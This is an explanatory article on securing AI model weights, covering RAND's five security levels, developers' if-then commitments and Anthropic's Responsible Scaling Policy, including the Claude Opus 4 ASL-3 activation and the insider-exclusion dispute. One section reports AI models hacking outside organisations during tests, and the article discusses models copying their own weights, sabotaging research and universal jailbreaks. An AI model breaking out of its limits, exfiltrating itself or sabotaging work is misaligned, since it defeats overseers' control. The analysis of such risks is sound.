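# What AI developers can do when a model's capabilities outrun the security of its weights

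## How a model can outrun its security, and the responses available

A large artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is in practice a very big file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer passes enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights little by little to improve its outputs. The finished weights encode what the model can do, so whoever copies them has the model. Weight security means the measures that keep outsiders, and the developer's own staff, from copying them.

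Since 2023, the leading developers have published policies that require stronger weight security for more dangerous models. These policies are hard to apply when a model gains a dangerous ability before its developer can stop a capable thief from stealing the weights. The developer can then delay training or release, restrict who uses the model, delete it, or carry on and accept the risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, both faced versions of this choice in 2026.

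### Why stealing a model is easier than training one

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that class cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Reproducing such a model requires chips, training data and know-how, but a thief who has the weights needs only computers to run it and a description of its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

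Training costs have since risen. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek news report of December 2026, says the strongest models require billions of dollars of investment. Serving a stolen model to millions of customers would still take a great deal of hardware, but a group that wants help with one weapon or one cyberattack would need much less.

A thief also gets a less restrained model than the public does. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use them. Holden Karnofsky pointed out in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, that anyone with the weights can undo the refusal training. The developer also can't monitor the stolen copy, because it runs on the thief's own machines.

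The developer can't patch or disable a stolen copy of a model, which keeps working as it did on the day of the theft. The developer may not even know about the theft, because a skilled intruder can copy weights without altering the original file, as SecurityWeek noted in 2024. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak led to a catastrophe, and Karnofsky judged in 2024 that even the best models probably lacked the abilities that would make one possible. A stolen model loses some of its commercial value as newer models overtake it. Time does much less to reduce the danger from a stolen model that can help make a pathogen, although delaying the theft gives governments and others longer to prepare.

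RAND listed 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, in nine groups. They range from exploiting unpatched software and bribing employees to armed break-ins, and attackers have used the vast majority of them against real organisations. Strong defences against one group do not make up for weak defences against another, so a developer with excellent network security can still lose the model through one forgotten, badly guarded copy of the weights.

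Rivals can also take part of a model's ability without access to the weights. In distillation, they ask a model a very large number of questions and train their own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a September warning by American agencies that six China-based firms had done this to Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Research methods can leak too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends its earlier work on weights to these methods, which are harder to contain because an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. Weights are a single digital object, terabytes in size, which is partly why RAND chose to concentrate on them.

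### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer's policy calls for stronger protections. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These policies most commonly cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

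In his primer, Karnofsky calls the kind of promise that goes with such a threshold an if-then commitment, an idea he helped develop in 2023. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary to have them ready. His example is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions "should not deploy or even store" the model until it can.

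The commitment's wording on storage matters for weight security because a developer that discovers the dangerous ability in a finished model already has the weights. Under a strict reading, it would have to delete them. Karnofsky concluded that in practice a developer would probably have to pause earlier, at the first warning signs. For the same reason, some policies leave a buffer and treat a model as having crossed the threshold when tests show that it is getting close.

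He saw two main advantages in the scheme. First, people who expect dangerous abilities soon and people who don't expect them at all can sign the same commitment, because it requires little of the second group beyond testing. Second, it gives developers a reason to plan, because a company that expects to reach the threshold in a given number of years knows when its security team must be ready.

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and promised to pause where protections fell short. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. The first version allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below with protections taken into account, on a scale that ended at "critical". Google DeepMind's early framework was looser and listed adding further protocols as an alternative to putting development on hold. At a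 summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve policies that existed by that December. Eleven cover weight security, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. These counts predate 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy and withdrew its promise to pause. The second version of OpenAI's policy, which METR's comparison includes, has two thresholds. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment and "appropriate security controls" during development. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

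Two features of the scheme make it likely that capabilities will get ahead of security. The first is that developers mostly use easier tests, because nobody can run the ideal experiment of giving novices a model and seeing whether they can build a weapon. If a model fails an easy test, the developer can conclude that it is well short of the threshold. If the model passes, the developer knows only that it can no longer rule out the danger, and it may not learn this until the model is already trained. The second is that a developer can train a much more capable model within a year, whereas RAND warned that some of the strongest protections may take years to put in place, since they involve rebuilding data centres and changing how researchers work.

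### The five security levels

The security a model's weights need depends on who might try to steal them. RAND therefore defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strength of the attacker each should stop. It set benchmark measures for each level after interviewing more than 30 specialists from governments, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures in RAND's benchmark |
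|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers; encryption in transit; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that resists copying; two independent layers of security |
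| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; protection of weights while chips are using them; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production; eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything below it. SL3 adds protection against insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. The attacker at SL4 and SL5 may be the same country, but at SL5 it wants the model more. A leading state can mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year but only a handful of the kind that SL5 should withstand. A model can therefore need more security even if the world's hackers haven't changed, because it has become valuable enough to be a higher priority for an intelligence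 agency. Karnofsky's example, in which the concern is terrorists, calls for something like SL3. A model that could give one state an advantage over another calls for SL4 or SL5.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A first revision of a dedicated standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in May 2026. RAND's experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND presented its benchmarks as guidance, not a compliance regime, so a statement that a company "is at SL3" is a judgement.

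The most recent judgement is a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, but Reuters could not verify the report. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to Newsit, OpenAI replied that it has many layers of protection and uses AI in them.

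Gupta reports that Anthropic had already acknowledged in August, in its *Risk Report* (2026), that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. The company added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level. The admission about insiders fits Rosen's "not even fully", because RAND counts insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop.

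Other outside estimates are similar. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier AI companies broadly at SL3. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, thought that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but said that none of this is public. The Financial Times assessments covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, so there is even less evidence on Google, Meta and xAI.

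In the same week, the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. Foreign intelligence services, not only criminals, have an obvious reason to steal a model with that ability, and SL3 does not aim to stop those services. Rosen said that stopping them would require isolation from outside networks, tighter control of suppliers and fewer employees with access, and that these steps could slow the companies' own work on new models.

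### What a developer can do in the meantime

Delaying training is the only response that gives the security team more time before the dangerous weights exist. Anthropic did this in late 2026, when it moved the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model from November to January. A delay doesn't protect the models the company already has, and the company has to begin it before anyone can be sure what the next model will be able to do.

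Withholding release is the response that the public sees most often. It stops strangers from putting dangerous requests to the model and from collecting the answers they would need for distillation. It does not prevent theft of the weights, which exist as soon as the model is trained and can be stolen from the computers that hold them. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes an example from August 2026, an unreleased "Model 2" that was more capable than Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and heavily used by the company's own staff. Anthropic had no plan to release it, and told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that it routinely trains and tests versions it does not intend to release. Somebody could copy the weights of any of these versions. Internal deployment, meaning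 use by the developer's own people and systems, can put an unreleased model on many machines and within reach of many accounts.

A developer can isolate a model's weights much more tightly if it does not sell the model. Customers expect a service that is always online, and RAND noted that this limits how far a developer can isolate the weights. Its SL5 benchmark makes an exception for production use because nobody yet knew how to serve customers from a fully isolated system. Withholding a model improves security only if the developer does isolate the weights further, and doing so means giving up most of the model's usefulness inside the company too.

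Restricting internal access addresses the problem more directly, since a spy might bribe or impersonate anyone who has access. Some of RAND's experts held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others called a cut that large unnecessary or unworkable. Copy-resistant software can ease the conflict between security and research by letting researchers use a model without being able to read its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how, in April 2026, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model on limited release. A developer that discovers this kind of access can revoke it, but it cannot disable a stolen copy of the weights.

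Interim protections are measures that a developer can put in place quickly but that fall short of the full standard. One example is the restricted computing clusters that Anthropic set up for its most sensitive models in 2026, which Mathur describes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. How much they help depends on whether they cover every copy of a model, including the checkpoints that developers save during and after training.

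Deleting a model's checkpoints removes the risk of theft, as long as the weights haven't already been stolen. It also destroys something that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make, which is a strong reason to expect developers to avoid it. Retiring a model, which means withdrawing it from use but keeping the weights, costs less but also protects less. It reduces the number of copies on working machines, but the stored copy can still be stolen.

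The last two responses do not make the weights any harder to steal. A developer can redefine the standard, for instance by raising the threshold or lowering the security it requires. This may be justified, because the early thresholds were guesses and a developer can learn that one was badly placed, but outsiders can't tell such a correction from an excuse. Alternatively, the developer can accept the risk, ideally publishing an estimate of the residual risk, the danger that remains with the protections in place.

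The table compares these responses across the places where weights can be stolen, a list adapted from the environments that RAND said a developer must protect. The entries are inferred from where copies of the weights are kept, not measured. RAND's list also includes models that customers run on their own premises, where the customer's security matters as much as the developer's.

| Response | During training | In storage | In internal use | In public service |
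|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay training | No new weights to steal while the delay lasts | Older checkpoints as exposed as before | No change for existing models | No change for existing models |
| Delay or limit release | No change | No change | No change; exposure grows if staff use the model more | Fewer or no outside users; less distillation and fewer serving machines |
| Restrict internal access | Lower if the limits cover the training team | Lower: fewer people can reach the files | Lower: fewer insiders and fewer accounts to hijack | Little change |
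| Add interim protections | Lower on the clusters covered | Lower if every copy is covered | Lower on the systems covered | Lower, but the service must stay online |
| Delete checkpoints | Ends if the developer also stops the run | Ends for the deleted copies, not for stolen ones | Ends | Ends |
| Retire a model but keep the file | Does not apply | No change | Ends or falls | Ends |
| Redefine the standard | No change | No change | No change | No change |
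| Accept the risk | No change | No change | No change | No change |

### Theft by people and escape by models

The incidents that widened support for a more cautious approach to AI in 2026 involved AI models acting outside the limits that people had set for them, not thefts of weights. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main incidents, none of which involved a developer losing its weights. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its models were running without their usual cyber safeguards for the test, and that a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

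The two dangers need different remedies. Encrypting stored weights would not have kept a connected model out of another company's servers. Monitoring models and sealing off the environments they work in does little against a bribed engineer with a copy of the weights. Both dangers would be present if a model copied its own weights to computers outside the developer's control, and some safety policies already include tests of whether a model can do this and keep running there. Some defences work against both dangers, such as a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, which works the same way whether a spy or the model is doing the copying. Anthropic's risk report also lists weight security among its measures for blocking a misbehaving model, along with sandboxing, which confines a model to a closed environment.

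Developers' announcements often cover both dangers at once, which makes it harder to tell what a given pause was for. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, giving two main purposes for the company's training delay: better security for the next model's weights, and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves more reliably as its developers intend. He did not say how much of the six weeks each needed.

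## Anthropic's first policy, 2023 to 2025: pause, restrict or delete

From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) included a promise to stop training if weight security fell behind its models' capabilities. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their deployment, or both, whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to protect them. The second version, which took effect in October 2024, replaced this general promise with a sequence of steps. If the company could not secure a dangerous model's weights in any other way, it would delete them.

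### The 2023 version: stop, then assess

The first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

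Anthropic based this threshold on what a thief could get out of a model. A model counted as ASL-3 if it already had the dangerous ability, or if further work costing less than 1% of what it cost to train would bring the ability out. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore did not lower its level, because a thief could almost certainly undo that training within that budget.

Anthropic also treated theft separately from misuse by customers. Protections against theft, which it called containment measures, had to be in place before it trained an ASL-3 model. Protections against misuse had to be in place only before anyone used the model, inside or outside the company, so Anthropic could train a model without them and hold it back. The ASL-3 standard required that criminals, terrorists and industrial spies be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and that theft be significantly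 expensive for a state.

The company planned to run warning tests during training. If a model triggered one and the ASL-3 security was ready, Anthropic would switch the security on and continue. If it wasn't ready, the company would pause training and work out how dangerous the model was. What happened next depended on the answer:

- If the test had been too cautious and the model was nowhere near ASL-3, Anthropic would write new tests, amend the policy with its board's approval, and resume.
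- If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next safety level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed ASL-3, the company would "immediately lock down access to the weights". The chief executive, the head of information security and others would then meet to decide whether the danger justified deleting them. Afterwards the company would investigate how it had overshot and change the policy to prevent a repeat.

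A separate rule covered models already on sale that turned out to be more capable than tests had shown. Anthropic would stop offering such a model to new customers, look for serious risks among existing customers, and add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving them.

In 2023, the warning tests were meant to stop training before a model became dangerous, so executives would consider deletion only if the testing system had failed. Pausing was the normal response. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to let business partners keep the models they already had while its staff built the missing protections. The one exception was an extreme emergency in which a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions, but only after consulting governments.

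### The fourfold interval and the sixfold buffer

Stopping in time depends on testing often enough, but developers cannot test continuously, because a serious test takes weeks of work and may require extra training to bring out what an unfinished model can do. Anthropic therefore set its warning tests to trigger below the capability level that worried it, and limited how far a model could advance between tests.

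Anthropic measured its models' progress in effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for gains from better methods. If a new technique gives the same result with half the calculation, a training run that uses it has twice the effective compute. Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. It aimed to set the warning level at one-sixth of the danger level.

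In the worst case, a model reaches the warning level just after a test. Setting the warning level at 100 units of effective compute shows how much room is left.

| Point in training | Effective compute | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled test | 99 | The model does not trigger the warning, so training continues |
| Warning level | 100 | The model would now trigger the warning, but no test is due |
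| Next scheduled test | 396 | The test triggers and the response procedure begins |
| Danger level | 600 | The model has the ability that requires stronger security |

At the second test, the model has about four times the effective compute of the warning level and would become dangerous at about 1.5 times its current amount (600 divided by 396). If a test falls exactly at the warning level, the full sixfold margin remains. In the worst case, Anthropic could let training continue for a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute while staff carried out the tests.

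How long that lasts depends on the speed of progress. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) estimated in a footnote that effective compute grew roughly 35-fold a year on average between 2018 and 2024. It multiplied a 4.2-fold yearly rise in computing, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and an informal threefold estimate for improvements after the main training. At that rate, a 1.5-fold rise takes about six weeks. The same document gave about a month as the ideal time for a full assessment. In a month, effective compute would grow 1.34-fold, and a further rise of only about 12% would then bring the model to the danger level.

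A single training run can move faster than the yearly average. A run that adds compute at a steady rate and reaches 600 units on day 90 passes 396 units on day 59, which leaves the testers a month. This assumes that ability grows in step with compute during a run, which Anthropic warned might not hold.

The 1.5-fold margin depends on a true sixfold gap between the warning level and the danger level. If the real gap is fourfold or less, a model can be dangerous by the time of the next test. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company thought the risk small because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly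 as models grew, but a sudden jump in one ability between two tests could use up the whole margin.

Weak testing would have the same effect. A test measures what the testers can get out of a model, and a thief with more time or better methods might get more. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. But the margin is only large enough to cover a small underestimate, because in the worst case, techniques worth more than a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute would eliminate it.

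Improvements made after the main training add to the problem if the measure of effective compute misses them. Anthropic's estimate of a threefold gain per year implies a factor of about 1.3 over three months. Multiplying this by the fourfold interval between tests gives about 5.3, which is still below six. Over six months the factor is about 1.7 and the product is 6.9, so the model could pass the danger level between tests.

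The second version extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic explained that three-month deadlines had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that the science was too immature to show how large a buffer should be. Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days late. At a growth rate of 35-fold a year, three days adds about 3%, so the delay mattered far less than the uncertainty about where the danger level was.

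### The 2024 version: interim measures before deletion

Under the 2023 version of the policy, a model needed stronger security once it had triggered a preset test. The second version, from October 2024, required Anthropic to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the decision. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about changes to the policy.

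If a model needed the ASL-3 Security Standard and Anthropic couldn't meet it at once, the company would first turn to interim measures. These had to give the same level of assurance as the full standard but be faster or simpler to put in place. Anthropic's example for weights was storing them on an isolated network used for nothing else. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve such a measure themselves but had to share the plan with the board and the trust.

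If no interim measure was adequate, the company would impose what it called stronger restrictions. If the concern was misuse, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one until the safeguards were ready. If the concern was theft, it would "delete model weights." Anthropic called this situation unlikely and expected to rarely need such restrictions.

Alongside these steps, the company would not train any model with capabilities comparable to or greater than those of the model that needed the security standard until that standard was in place. It would compare each new model with the existing one during pretraining and, if the new one had caught up, "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". A footnote defined "comparable" as at least equal in effective compute. Training could resume before the safeguards against misuse were finished.

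| Situation | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Model close to the threshold, security ready | Switch the security on and continue training | Apply the ASL-3 standard, check that the model doesn't need more, and continue |
| Model close to the threshold, security not ready | Pause training until the security is in place | Protect the weights with interim measures; don't train an equal or stronger model |
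| Model past the threshold, security not ready | Lock down the weights; executives consider deletion | As above, but delete the weights if no interim measure is adequate |
| Model already on sale is more capable than tests showed | Stop new sales, review existing use, add minimum safeguards | Add interim safeguards; withdraw the model if they are inadequate |

The wording on deletion became firmer. Under the 2023 policy, executives would "determine whether" to delete, while the 2024 version stated that the company "will delete." In practice, the 2024 version made deletion less likely because the company could avoid it by finding an adequate interim measure.

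The pause clause was narrower than before, but there were fewer ways to avoid it. As worded, it applied even if interim measures adequately protected the existing model. A likely reason is that a finished model can be kept on a small isolated network, while a new one in training produces many checkpoints on a very large cluster that thousands of other jobs may depend on. Anthropic could still train weaker models. It was less clear whether it could keep improving the existing model through reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model learns by trial, error and reward, because the company planned to enforce the pause by monitoring pretraining.

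Anthropic weakened its commitment to prepare for a pause. In 2023 it had promised to plan its finances for one, but in 2024 it promised to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" that pauses might happen. Employees and investors who have been told that a pause is possible are less likely to resist it, but the company would still need money to cover the cost of idle computers.

### Would a developer delete a model?

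Deletion would prevent theft only if the company deleted the final model, the checkpoints saved late in training, versions adapted for particular customers, and every copy on a cloud partner's machines. If it had trained smaller models on the deleted model's answers, some of them might also have the dangerous ability. The code, data and training methods would survive, so the company could train the same model again, and so could a thief who had stolen them and had enough chips. This is why the policy needed the halt to training as well as the deletion clause.

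The cost of deleting a model depends on how recent the last safe checkpoint is. Suppose a model was below the threshold at one test and above it at the next, when it had been trained with four times as much compute. The company could keep the earlier checkpoint but would lose three quarters of the work. For a model that cost $200 million, that would be $150 million, before counting the lost months and any sales the model was already making. Researchers would also be unable to study the model to find out how it had become dangerous, even though the 2023 version of the policy called for a detailed investigation after this kind of mistake.

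A developer can also copy the weights to disks, disconnect them from every network and put them under guard, which is cheaper than deletion. Nobody can use the model in storage, so the company loses as much income as it would by deleting the model, but it can bring the model back when the security is ready. Anthropic's example of an isolated network is a less extreme form of the same idea. The deletion clause would apply only if such storage were itself inadequate, for instance because a state had recruited the guards. It is hard to imagine such storage failing against the criminals and terrorists whom the ASL-3 standard chiefly aimed to stop.

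One advantage of deletion over storage is that the company can't change its mind. A company that stores a finished model always has a reason to decide that its security is good enough after all, and the pressure to release the model will grow if a rival releases something similar. The company's own managers are unlikely to make this argument, but it is a good one for anyone who doubts that the company will keep its promises under that pressure.

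The people who would have to order a deletion would also have to explain the loss to investors. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether an interim measure was adequate, and no outsider had to agree before they acted. They seem very likely to find one adequate. Anthropic's public log, which covers October 2024 to May 2026, records no deletion of a model under the policy. A company might not announce a deletion, but it would have little reason to hide one, since deleting a model would be strong evidence that it took its policy seriously. Deleting only the surplus copies in less secure places is more plausible and would sacrifice much less.

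### Claude Opus 4: stronger security before the threshold was confirmed

The policy had its first real test on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To judge whether a model had reached it, the company compared what attackers with funding, a basic scientific education and up to a year could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023.

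According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold that the ordinary ASL-2 protections were sufficient. But it had improved on some tasks that stand in for the steps of making a biological weapon, and the company expected its successors to approach or cross the threshold. Anthropic therefore decided to prepare the stronger protections for its next top model, whether or not it had established that the model needed them.

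Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on several of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, but it had not shown that the model was above it either. The company called its activation of ASL-3 "precautionary and provisional" and said it might remove the protections if further study showed they were unnecessary. It ruled out the need for ASL-4 and released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

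Anthropic had good reasons not to wait for certainty. Tests take longer to interpret as a model gets closer to a threshold, so waiting would have left the weights with only the weaker protection for longer. Starting early also gave the company a chance to find faults in the new system before it was most needed. Anthropic wrote that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect".

Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. No one could access the weights without a second person's authorisation. Staff computers would run only approved software, and changes to important systems had to go through stricter checks. In October 2024, Anthropic had also published a plan to plant fake model weights in its systems that would set off an alarm if anyone touched them.

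The least conventional control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Model weights are very large, so a thief who wants them has to move far more data than one who wants passwords or emails. For example, a two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second, and more than 18 days at a hundredth of that speed. The actual limits would depend on the system, but the method works even if an attacker has broken into most of the network, because slower copying gives security staff more time to notice the traffic and block it. The company called its first version of these limits preliminary, and expected later ones to be tight enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

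The ASL-3 standard was meant to make Anthropic "highly protected" against most attackers, including activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees up to a point, and state programmes that attack many targets at once with known methods. It left out state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic and about ten private groups with similar resources. Anthropic argued that a model at this threshold would add little to what these attackers could already do. It expected the standard to require 5 to 10% of its staff to work on security or related tasks.

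By Anthropic's own account, the security was ready when Opus 4 needed it, so the company announced no pause and had no need to take harder steps such as deleting the model. The rule about proof worked as intended in 2025, because Opus 4 received stronger protection when it might be dangerous, before anyone had established that it was. The case doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the security had been late.

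That depends partly on how Anthropic judged its own readiness, and outsiders had little say in this. A few weeks after the release, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) objected that developers were setting their own thresholds and deciding whether a model had crossed them. Google had reported earlier that year that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for cyberattacks, and it too was the only judge of what that meant. The paper called for independent bodies to help set the thresholds and for companies' response plans to include refusing to release a model.

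### Which insiders the standard had to stop

Anthropic changed its security standard eight days before it released Opus 4, and soon afterwards announced that it had met the standard. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective from 14 May 2025, amended a footnote about insiders, meaning people who work for the company and might steal the weights or help someone else steal them.

Under the October 2024 wording, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new footnote left out all insiders working for states and all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who had lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or could request access for a limited time. An engineer entitled to request access would count as sophisticated even with no talent for hacking. The standard therefore no longer covered the people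 best placed to take the weights.

In the changelog, the company justified this by considering how each threshold could lead to disaster. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably gets past a model's protections, than through theft, and that the relatively few employees who could steal the weights did not change the risk much. The other threshold that called for the standard was the ability to do all the work of a junior AI researcher. There, Anthropic worried that the model itself might sabotage the company's work, which could happen without anyone stealing the weights.

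The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks, because a single thief can give the weights to many users. If one of the few employees able to steal them put the file on the internet, anyone could get a copy without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't fix this afterwards the way it can block a jailbreak. The argument works better for an insider who sells the weights to a single buyer who doesn't share them, but that buyer might still be the kind of terrorist group that the standard was supposed to stop.

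Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published the best-known criticism the day after the release, accusing Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" (Greenblatt, 2025, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*). He noted that outsiders did not know how many employees had the relevant kind of access, because the company had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights. If most technical staff could request that access, the change was large.

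He also thought that the exception undermined the protection against outsiders. Criminal groups commonly break into a company by taking over an employee's account, which gives them that employee's access. A company that isn't secure against its own engineers may therefore not be secure against someone who has stolen an engineer's password. Two-person authorisation helps, since the thief would need a second account or a careless colleague, but the standard no longer required Anthropic to be able to stop a determined thief with an engineer's access.

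Greenblatt argued that a stolen model able to do a junior researcher's work would speed up AI research by whoever stole it, including developers with worse safety practices. He added that the ASL-3 standard had to remain adequate until a model reached the next threshold, which might be the ability to greatly accelerate AI progress. He accepted that the standard was defensible for the weapons threshold alone, considered most other companies' commitments weaker, and didn't think the risk from Opus 4 was very high.

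The timing also raised the question of whether Anthropic had complied with its own policy. As soon as it could no longer show that Opus 4 was below the threshold, the company had to meet the ASL-3 security standard or use equivalent interim measures. If its security met the new wording but not the old, it might have been in breach before 14 May. Greenblatt also offered innocent explanations. Anthropic might have had temporary measures that met the old wording but were too burdensome to keep up, or it might have deleted the copies outside its most secure storage until the change took effect. Anthropic has not published the date on which it decided that Opus 4 needed the standard, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

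Anthropic described version 2.2 as a minor revision. Its announcement of the ASL-3 protections listed more sophisticated insider threats among the things it would keep working on, which suggests that it regarded the exclusion as a limit on what it had to prove and still cared about such thefts. When critics raised the matter again, an Anthropic employee made a similar point online, saying that an attacker outside the standard's scope could still cause what the company would treat as a security incident. The employee's personal impression was that the standard did cover staff at partner companies who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. The footnote doesn't settle this question, which matters because some copies of Claude's weights are on other companies' machines.

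### Redefining the standard

Anthropic redefined the standard by changing the insider rule, which was quicker than meeting the standard or stopping work. The policy had allowed for such changes from the start. If an early test proved too cautious, the company could replace it and carry on, as long as it revised the policy first. The board had to approve each revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company had to publish the new text before it took effect.

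By May 2025, Anthropic had made several changes that reduced or loosened what it had originally promised.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An early ability to operate and copy itself no longer calls for ASL-3 automatically; it prompts further tests | At the levels first chosen, the ability didn't need ASL-3 protections |
| October 2024 | Calendar interval between tests goes from three months to six | Teams were rushing their tests |
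| October 2024 | The sixfold buffer goes | Nobody could measure it reliably |
| October 2024 | Goals and criteria replace most of the specific ASL-3 safeguards | More freedom to adapt as understanding improves |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define each level's tests before building models at the level below | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups |
| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard excludes insiders who can reach the systems that process weights | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks at this level |

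Several of these revisions look like honest corrections. Nobody could measure the sixfold buffer, and a company that kept promising it would have been misleading the public. Other revisions made the policy stricter. The requirement to show that a model was below the threshold was tougher than a list of preset tests, and Opus 4 received ASL-3 protections only because of this requirement. In March 2025, Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme.

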